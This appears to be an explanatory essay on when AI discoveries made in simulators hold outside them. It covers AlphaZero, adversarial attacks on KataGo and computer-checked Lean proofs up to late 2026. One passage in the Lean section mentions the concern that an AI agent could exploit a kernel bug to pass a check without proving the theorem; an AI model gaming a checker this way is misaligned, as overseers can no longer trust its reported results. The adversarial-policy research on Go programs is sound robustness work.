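# Discovery where the simulator is the world and where it is only a model of it

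## What it means for a simulator to be the world or a model of it

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and, usually, a reward, with no effect outside the computer. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn in simulators because practice there is fast and mistakes do no harm. Some have made discoveries this way, including new strategies in Go and new methods for multiplying matrices. The value of such a discovery depends on whether the simulator reproduces its subject exactly or only approximates it. A winning line found in a chess program is also a winning line in chess, because the program applies the game's actual rules. But a chemistry program only approximates how atoms behave, so a crystal that is stable in the program may not exist outside it.

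A chess program contains the rules of chess, and those rules alone determine whether a position is won or lost. A chemistry program contains equations that approximate how atoms behave, so a crystal that is stable in the program may not be stable in reality. A longer search would find more winning lines and more candidate crystals, but it would not make the equations more accurate.

### How a system learns in a simulator

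In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward, which is a number. A chess program might return 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward until the game ends. The system's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. During training, the policy picks an action, and the simulator returns the next state and the reward. After many such steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the loop repeats.

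In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system produces its own training data by playing against itself or setting itself tasks. One policy plays both White and Black, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner, and nobody has to supply records of human games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go this way.

This kind of discovery requires a checker, which is a way to determine whether a result counts as correct. The checker may be a game's scoring rule, a test suite, a measurement or a proof checker (a program that tests every step of a formal proof). It applies a specification, a formal statement of what is wanted, which may differ from what people meant. For example, a hospital that asks a program to minimise average waiting time can get a schedule that passes the check but makes a few patients wait for months.

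### Three questions about a domain

In a rule-defined domain, such as chess, the rules determine the facts, and the simulator contains those rules in full. In a modelled domain, such as chemistry, something outside the simulator determines the facts, and the simulator only approximates it. Let f(s, a) be the state that the simulator returns after action a in state s, and let g(s, a) be the state that would really follow. Simulator error is the difference between the two. In chess, f and g are the same function because the rules define what would really follow. In chemistry, they are different functions that are, at best, close in the cases that matter.

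One can place a domain by asking what determines the next state, what determines whether the result is good, and whether the simulator's state leaves anything out. The last question is the easiest to overlook. A chess position, with a record of castling rights and repeated positions, contains everything the rules refer to. For most simulated things, the simulator's state does leave something out. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it really calculates. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, replies that virtual worlds always implement their source material selectively, using a virtual car as his example.

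A simulator can be the world for one question about an activity and only a model for another. In chess, the rules define which line wins, but who will win a game on Saturday has to be modelled, and a program that represents only the board leaves out most of what affects the result. García-Carpintero's *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds* quotes tournament rules that such a program doesn't need. For example, a player must press the clock with the hand that moved the piece, and under one rulebook an illegal move stands if nobody notices it until both players have made ten more moves.

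| Activity | What fixes the next state | What fixes whether the result is good | What the simulator's state leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess in a program | The rules | The rules | Nothing |
| A tournament game | The rules, and two players who make mistakes | The rules, as an arbiter applies them | Fatigue, nerves, illegal moves that nobody notices |
| A method for multiplying matrices | Algebra | Algebra for correctness, a stopwatch for speed | Nothing for correctness, the chip for speed |
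| Fitting a molecule to a protein | Physics | A laboratory test | Much of the molecule's surroundings |
| Chemical dosing in a water plant | Chemistry and the flow of water | Measured water quality and cost | Whatever the sensors miss |

### Rules that create the facts

Searle's (2018) distinction between regulative and constitutive rules helps explain why the rules of chess settle so much. Regulative rules govern something people already do, while constitutive rules create the activity they govern. The rule that Americans drive on the right is regulative, because people could drive before it existed. The rule that the king moves one square at a time is constitutive, because without it and enough of the others there would be no chess to regulate. Constitutive rules have the form "x counts as y in context c". For example, moving one square counts as a legal move for the king but not for the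 knight. These rules can also build on one another. Uttering a sentence can count as making a promise, and making certain promises counts as taking on a legal obligation. In chess, an attack on the king counts as check, check with no legal escape counts as mate, and mate counts as a win.

Searle calls the facts that arise in this way institutional facts, and contrasts them with brute facts, which need no institution. His professorship at Berkeley is an institutional fact, while the Earth's distance of 93 million miles from the Sun is a brute fact, although stating it requires a system of measurement. Institutional facts exist only because people accept the rules, but they are not matters of opinion. For example, a piece of paper either is or is not a $20 bill. A programmer can copy the rules of chess into a simulator in full, but has to rely on a measurement for the distance to the Sun, and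 that measurement may be wrong.

Searle's distinction only loosely matches the one between rule-defined and modelled domains, though. For example, money is entirely institutional, but no set of rules determines how people will use it.

Haugeland (1981) gives a tighter condition in *Semantic engines*. He describes a formal system as a game of manipulating tokens according to rules, with three properties. It is self-contained, so the weather, the economy or a fire in the building makes no difference to it. Every relevant feature is perfectly definite, with no borderline cases. And checking whether a move is legal takes a finite number of steps. Politics and courtship are not self-contained, since almost anything might turn out to matter in them.

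Haugeland uses these properties to show why chess in a computer is the same game as chess on a table. Two formal systems are equivalent if every position in one has a unique counterpart in the other, the starting positions correspond, and every move in one has a matching move between the corresponding positions in the other. His example compares peg solitaire, where pegs jump over one another until one remains, with a game in which a player switches dominoes between two baskets three at a time. Labeling each domino with a hole on the board shows that these are the same game, though they look unrelated. Haugeland places mathematics and logic, considered as formal systems, in the same category as chess, because the rules for manipulating their symbols do not depend on what the symbols mean.

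The equivalence holds only if the programmer got the rules right; a program with a faulty castling rule simulates some other game. The rules are finite and definite, so someone can check the program against them. A second qualification concerns cheating. Some readers of Searle conclude that a person who breaks a constitutive rule has stopped playing. García-Carpintero objects with the case of Gaylord Perry, a Hall of Fame pitcher who threw illegal spitballs throughout his career but was surely playing baseball. On García-Carpintero's view, constitutive rules fix what is permitted but leave violations possible, so a chess program that rejects every illegal move omits something that real games include. This does not matter for the winning line, which consists of legal moves.

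### Models of open systems

Natural systems lack the self-containment that Haugeland requires. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the classic argument about what this means for computer models. They hold that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of demonstrating its truth, because only closed systems, such as proofs in logic and mathematics, can be verified. To illustrate openness, they imagine someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker does not stay home because the speaker's mother has died. The statement was incomplete rather than false, and no one could have listed beforehand everything that might interfere.

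A model of groundwater is open in several ways. It needs values for the porosity and conductivity of the rock, and the data on these are always incomplete. Geologists measure them on small samples, while one element of the model may span kilometres, and the relation between the two scales is generally unknown. The equations average over the pores, so they leave out whatever happens inside a pore. Drilling more holes would provide more data, but Oreskes and colleagues point out that closely spaced holes may change the properties that the geologists want to measure.

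Comparing the model with observations is a limited test of it. If the two disagree, the modeller often cannot tell whether the fault lies in the main hypothesis or in one of the many auxiliary assumptions. If they agree, other models might have fitted the data equally well, or two errors might have cancelled each other out. Modellers usually adjust the parameters until the model fits past data well, but a good fit does not guarantee accurate predictions. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with later events. None of the models had predicted accurately. They conclude that observations can confirm a model only partially and to varying degrees, and they see models as mainly useful as heuristics for deciding what to study further.

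This argument gives no special reason to distrust simulators. Oreskes and colleagues accept that it rules out verifying any scientific hypothesis, and people rely on plenty of those. Modellers also disagreed about the conclusion. Two years later, Rykiel (1996), writing on ecology, found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. Whoever is right, a careful enough reading of the code can show that a chess program is correct but not that a groundwater model is, because part of the evidence for the groundwater model is underground. Even if the model's equation solver perfectly matches an exact solution, that does not show whether either solution describes the rock.

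### Working out consequences and learning facts

In a rule-defined domain, discovery means working out the consequences of the rules. The rules of chess already determine, for every position, whether White can force a win. Nobody knows most of these answers because there are far too many positions to examine, but finding one takes only computation. That computation can be hard enough for the result to count as a discovery. University of Colorado course notes on Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial* argue that people may hold correct premises and still find it difficult to discover what those premises imply. The notes make this point in reply to the objection that a simulation can never reveal anything new because it is no better than its assumptions.

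The notes give weather prediction as an example, which shows that modelled domains also have consequences to work out. A search through a chemistry program works out the program's consequences, just as a search through a chess program does. But a consequence of the chemistry program is only a statement about the program. Applying it to a real crystal requires the further premise that the program's approximations hold for that crystal, and the program's rules don't determine whether they do. Someone has to find out by taking measurements or trying to make the crystal.

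Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that in economics both models and experiments can surprise the person who runs them, but only experiments can confound, meaning produce a result that existing theory cannot explain. An economist who builds a mathematical model knows what went into it, so even an unexpected result can in principle be traced back to those ingredients. An experiment involves real people making real decisions, and they may do something that no theory has prepared the experimenter for.

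Morgan's main case is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. He gave students cards with reservation prices, the limits at which they should buy or sell, and let them bargain in pairs. The prices came from a standard model of supply and demand. The students traded more than the model predicted, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin came to doubt that such a market tends towards equilibrium. Morgan observes that if his rules had forced the students to act as the theory assumed, they would have converged on the predicted price and he would have learned nothing. So an experiment can lose its power to confound if its design leaves the subjects no freedom.

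French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, think the discussion of surprise should also cover thought experiments and theoretical derivations. That seems right, since a proof can overturn what mathematicians expected, and it fits the distinction between the two kinds of domain. Every result from a chess simulator follows from the rules the programmer put in, which is no defect because those rules are chess. Results from a chemistry simulator also follow from what the programmer put in, but there this limits what can be discovered. A search can show that the equations imply something astonishing, but it may take an experiment to show that they are wrong.

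### Solving a simulator and using it as a proxy

Researchers in any domain can also want different things from a simulator. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) starts from the fact that actions in a simulator have no consequences outside it. A learner can therefore do things that no real setting permits, such as train in many copies of the environment at once, reset to any state, and repeat an action from the same state to see the range of outcomes.

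Someone who wants to solve a simulator is looking for the best policy in that particular program and should use all of these privileges. Others use the simulator as a proxy to learn how an algorithm would learn in deployment, where there is a single environment whose workings the practitioner does not control and every reward during learning counts. For example, an algorithm that learns while it doses chemicals in a real water plant has only one plant and cannot undo a bad week. To study that situation faithfully, a researcher has to give up the copies and resets, and score the reward collected during learning instead of the best policy found by the end.

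Confusing the two aims can lead people to choose the wrong method for either one. Vandergrift and colleagues ran PQN, a fast learning algorithm that uses up to 1,024 copies of a simulator, on a small arcade-style game with 128 copies and then with one. It was much slower with one copy, so a practitioner who chose it for its speed would be disappointed in a real plant. They also let an algorithm restart from random states during the first two million steps of a standard task, driving a car up a hill. It ended with a better policy than the same algorithm without resets, and it kept the advantage after the resets stopped. Researchers who avoid resets out of habit, when they only want to solve the simulator, miss that improvement.

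This distinction differs from the one between rule-defined and modelled domains, as the paper's examples show. The solved simulators that Vandergrift and colleagues list include the game of Go, the matrix multiplication problem that DeepMind's AlphaTensor worked on, and a program for finding molecules that dock with a protein. A solution to either of the first two is a fact about Go or algebra, but a solution to the third is a molecule that scores well in the program and may or may not bind to the protein. Copies and resets speed up the search in all three, but they don't reduce simulator error, because every copy of the docking program uses the same approximation.

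Vandergrift and colleagues set aside a third use as separate. In "sim2real" (simulation to reality) work, engineers train a policy in a detailed simulator of a real task and then deploy it in the task itself. Solving the simulator is one step, and much of the research concerns the gap that appears when engineers run the policy on the real machine. In sim2real the policy has to carry over to the real task, while in proxy research only a lesson about which algorithms learn well has to carry over. Transfer, the use in one domain of an ability learned in another, is a stronger requirement than either. For example, a system that had learned to plan by playing chess would have to plan better in chemistry as a result.

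## How Go and chess programs learn from the rules alone

Board games are the simplest rule-defined domains. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by studying millions of moves from amateur games of Go, but its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone. It began by moving at random, and within hours or days it could beat a champion program in each game.

### The learning loop

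AlphaZero combines a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters) and a tree search, which explores the positions that could follow from the current one. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how the network and the search improve each other.

Given a position s, the network returns a probability P(s, a) for each move a, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search then tests these proposals in a series of simulations. Each simulation follows one line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the line. At each step, programs of this type follow the move with the highest value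 of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after move a, N(s, a) is how many times the search has tried that move, N(s) is the total number of tries across all moves from s, and c controls how much the search explores. A move that has turned out well has a high Q. The second term is large for a move that the network favours but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries that move again.

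After the simulations, the program plays the move that the search tried most often, or picks one at random in proportion to how often each was tried. These proportions, written π, are usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities because the search takes later moves into account. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. In the example, White can force checkmate in two moves by giving up the queen. The network gave a knight move a probability of 61% and the queen move only 16%, but the search switched to the queen move after 11 positions and found the mate after 15.

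The search relies on the exact rules to tell it which moves are legal and where they lead. The rules also score the finished game, which gives a result z of 1, 0 or −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(s, a) + k‖θ‖²

If the network had valued a position at 0.2 for White and White went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training would push the estimate up. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's proportions, so the network learns to propose immediately the moves that the search needed many simulations to find. The last term, weighted by a constant k, keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games, and the search produces better proportions for the network to learn from.

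Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the results, reports that the program played millions of games against itself.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
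| Shogi | About 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | About 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network compensated by focusing the search on the most promising moves.

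### Why self-play needs no model of the opponent

AlphaZero beat Stockfish without having trained against it. Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a player only needs to find a minimax strategy, which makes the worst result any opponent could force as good as possible, and does not have to predict what a particular opponent will do. That worst result is the value of the game.

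A small game of Nim shows how this works. The players take turns removing counters, as many as they like from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose one heap holds one counter and another holds two. It is easiest to work backwards:

- A player who faces a single heap takes all of it and wins.
- A player who faces two heaps of one has to take one counter, and the opponent takes the other and wins.
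- So the first player should take one counter from the heap of two. This leaves two heaps of one, and the first player wins whatever the opponent does.

Either of the other opening moves leaves a single heap, which a competent opponent clears. A player who expects a careless opponent might still take the lone counter and hope the opponent removes only one of the remaining two. That plan depends on a model of the opponent and loses if the model is wrong.

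Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when strategy x meets strategy y. A minimax strategy x* makes the minimum of u(x, y) over all y as large as possible. If that minimum is V, then u(x*, y) is at least V for every y, including strategies that nobody has thought of yet. Against a weak opponent, a minimax player may gain less than a player who knows that opponent's habits. The guarantee is also weak in a game of alliances such as Diplomacy, where the other players can combine to make anyone lose.

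In self-play, a program searches for a minimax strategy by exploiting its own mistakes. When one side finds a weakness in the other, the other side loses games, and training corrects the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy.

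The proof does not cover real programs. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to work backwards through. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, on games and reinforcement learning, Plaat (2026) explains that a minimax search tries every move because a deep attack may lie behind a harmless-looking one. AlphaZero's method, Monte Carlo tree search, deliberately leaves moves out. It works much better in Go, but it may leave out the move that matters.

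### What the programs discovered

The best-known discovery is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go professionals. Commentators almost unanimously said that no human would have played it. According to Dean (2026) in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, DeepMind's engineers examined the algorithm and estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

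AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people knew about chess without ever seeing a human game. It arrived at the common human openings, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found counterparts of many human chess concepts in its network. This suggests that those concepts reflect the structure of chess and are not merely conventions people inherited from one another. AlphaZero also departed from human practice. In chess it sacrificed pieces for advantages that came much later, and in shogi it sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, which the champion Yoshiharu Habu said went against shogi theory.

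Players can study such moves, but the program does not explain them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract the ideas behind AlphaZero's chess. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines its search preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. They then turned each pattern into a set of puzzles. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

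Four grandmasters solved puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. But each saw only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer. Nobody took the second test without having seen AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may come from practice or easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which may not be the best one even though AlphaZero is stronger than any grandmaster.

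It is also unclear how much expert players in general have gained. Shin and colleagues concluded in a 2023 study of Go that superhuman AI can improve human decisions. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the study's data suggest a minimal effect on performance.

### What made Go convenient

In a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo, in context*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed seven properties that made Go convenient for AlphaGo:

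- The rules are deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same position.
- Both players can see everything that matters.
- The moves are discrete, whereas a robot has to choose among continuous forces at its joints.
- The program has a perfect simulator, namely the game itself.
- A game is fairly short, at about 200 moves.
- Scoring is clear and fast, so the program can win and lose millions of times.
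- Large collections of human games exist for it to start from.

Karpathy compared this with a robot that picks items in a warehouse, which lacks most of these advantages. Its motors are imprecise, it can't always see what it needs, and physics simulators reproduce contact between objects poorly.

Later programs did without some of these advantages. AlphaZero learned without human games, and its successor MuZero planned without the rules. DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go and also mastered a set of Atari games. MuZero turns the current position into an internal state and learns to predict how each action changes that state. The state only has to support predictions of how good the position is, which action is best and how good the last action was, so it doesn't have to be a picture of the board.

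But MuZero still needs the real game for training. A program containing the actual rules lists the legal moves in the current position, carries out the move MuZero chooses and determines the winner. The training algorithm then fits MuZero's predictions to those results. An error in the learned model may lead the search to choose a bad move, but it cannot change who won, so MuZero still learns from correct results.

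### Where the learned policy is still wrong

The rules determine the true result of every finished game. But the network learns only from positions that occur in its training games, and has to generalise to all the others. In self-play, both sides also tend to play the same way. If neither side steers towards a certain kind of position, such positions seldom occur in training, and the program may misjudge them without losing games as a result.

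Such errors can remain even after a great deal of search. Zhou and Riis describe a game against a version of Stockfish in which Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Its network gave the first of those moves a lower probability than a rook check, and its search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess search would typically find it almost at once.

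Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its replies. Ordinary self-play doesn't use such a model of the opponent. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%.

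The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo misjudges this threat until it is too late. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help. The attack also works on other strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page on the research.

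An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass too soon. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, it lost the points for territory that still contained a few enemy stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, so one could blame that defeat on the scoring rules. The ring attack is harder to blame on the rules, because KataGo loses its stones by ordinary capture.

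A policy's exploitability is the amount by which its best possible opponent can exceed the value of the game. A minimax strategy has an exploitability of zero, but these defeats show that KataGo's is large. Beating every professional had given little sign of this, because professionals had not been trying to create rings.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training games, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained that adversary further and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. They then alternated between training the defender and training the adversary for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained adversary beat it in 81% of games when it searched 512 positions per move. That adversary won only 4% of games when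 the defender searched 4,096 positions, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the research. But a different adversary won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536.

Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may stop exploring too early and settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails when the stones form a ring.

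KataGo also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to trick it. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested it on Go endgames that another program can solve exactly because secure stones divide the board into small, separate areas. On 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, a strong version of KataGo with a short search found a winning move 74% of the time. When it played out easier positions against the exact solver, it kept the win in 91% of games. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing move when it searched longer. It rated the losing moves highly throughout, so the extra search did not help it tell them from the winning ones.

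Zhou and Riis chose Nim for a similar test, because a simple calculation gives the right move in every position. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing if every column has an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise. For example, heaps of one and two are 01 and 10, with a single 1 in each column, so the player to move can win. It is hard to train a neural network to tell whether a long row of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, because changing any one digit reverses the answer. Part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, but hiding even a small part of a Nim position can leave no indication of who is winning.

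Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one. Taking the heap of two wins, because after that the players can only take turns removing single counters. A program can become a champion by memorising that move, without learning to tell odd from even as an expert would have to.

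They trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, it could tell winning from losing positions about 90% of the time. With six, its accuracy fell to a little over 60%, and with seven it did barely better than chance. The seven-heap program still got better at beating its earlier versions before its progress stalled, so its rating rose even though it had learned little about the game as a whole. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a similar gap in another game with a known solution. AlphaZero's method found the perfect move on every winning turn on square boards of 9×9 and 10×10, but matched perfect play only 61% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47% on a 10×11 board.

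The Nim runs used small networks and a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's computing power, so a larger run might do better. Nim is also unusually hard for neural networks because it depends much more than most games on telling odd from even. But seven-heap Nim has only 645,120 positions, and a few lines of code that apply the binary rule can play all of them perfectly.

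## Formal mathematics and computer-checked proof

Formal mathematics, like chess, is defined by rules, but a flawed policy does less harm there than in a game. A self-taught Go program can beat every professional and still misjudge a ring of stones, and its wins give little sign of the weakness. In formal mathematics, the system produces a proof in which a computer can check every step, so a bad policy may fail to find a proof but cannot make an invalid one pass the check.

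### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. It is the most popular such system among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Lean's library, Mathlib, as the main reason for using it. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can cite any of these theorems and definitions.

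Here is a small theorem with a three-line proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The top line states that for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds. The command `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p. The second half of h proves q, and the first half proves p.

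Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean computes the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. The three lines in the example build a pair from h.right and h.left, in that order. Since h has the type p ∧ q, h.right has the type q and h.left has the type p, so the pair has the type q ∧ p, as required. If the first element were h.left instead, it would be a proof of p where the goal was q, and Lean would reject it.

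A small component called the kernel makes the final comparison. It checks the finished expression regardless of what produced it, even if commands such as `constructor`, which are programs, contain mistakes or a language model picked them for bad reasons.

The kernel is also a program, and a bug in it would have the same effect as a faulty castling rule in a chess program. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls a short spike of such bugs that year, in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, but Breitner had seen this only from agents told to try it. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal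 proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

### Proving as a game

| | Chess | Proving in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| State | The position | The goals still to prove, and the assumptions available for each |
| Move | A legal move | A command such as `constructor` |
| Next state | The position after the move | The goals that remain after Lean runs the command |
| Win | Checkmate | No goals remain and the kernel accepts the proof |

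The example above starts with one goal. The first move turns it into two, and the next two moves remove them one at a time.

Proving is harder to learn than chess in at least two ways. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a command in Lean can contain any expression, including an intermediate claim that nobody has written down before, so the policy cannot rank every move and has to generate some worth trying. A prover also gets little information from failure. A lost game of chess shows that something went wrong, but a failed search for a proof does not show that the statement is false, which would require a proof of its negation.

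Theorem proving also has no opponent that improves along with the learner. Each theorem is a new starting position, and a person or a program has to supply theorems of suitable difficulty. A system learns little from theorems it can already prove and gets no reward from theorems far beyond its ability.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early attempt to run AlphaZero's method on this game at large scale. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

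Hubert and colleagues began by making starting positions, which were formal statements to prove. Far more problems existed in ordinary language than in Lean, so they built a translator on Google's Gemini language model. It turned about a million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million formal statements. A wrong translation does little harm at this stage, because proving a statement other than the intended one is still practice.

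AlphaProof then used reinforcement learning. It tried to prove the statements by proposing steps and searching through the states they led to. Lean checked each finished proof, and training made the steps in successful proofs more likely. As in AlphaZero, the improved policy guided later searches, so AlphaProof began to prove problems it had failed to prove before, and those proofs became further training data.

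This general training was not enough for the hardest problems, so AlphaProof used a method called Test-Time RL, in which it generated millions of variants of the problem and trained on those. If a problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variant might concern only even numbers or have a weaker conclusion. Some variants are easy enough for the system to prove, so it earns rewards and adapts to the problem even while it cannot yet prove the original.

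In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest problem of the year. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they matched the score of a silver medallist, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced as the first AI result at that level. AlphaProof needed days of computation, and people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

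### From contest problems to open ones

Two years later, AI systems were writing formal proofs far longer than any by people. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, had taken about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a model had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. The model translated known mathematics, and Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that it followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof. Xena is the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a more modern proof of the theorem.

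In the same autumn, AI systems also proved new results. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on fewer than one in ten. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can subscribe to.

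About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had none because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. A reader can miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean's kernel would reject the step that depends on it. The withdrawals show that careful readers still have to check the other manuscripts without code, not that those manuscripts are unreliable.

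On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, and the company had a Lean version the next day. The conjecture concerns waves, which can focus very sharply for an instant but are much less focused at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof on October 26, along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that also has a Lean version. This hypothesis puts a limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Computer scientists had widely believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it. Working out the consequences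 of fixed rules can evidently contradict what experts expect.

The best-known result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function ζ, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib's version is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

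Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but nobody needed to. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
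- Several proof checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate set of checks and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author can declare any claim as a new axiom, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from it.

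### What the systems took from people

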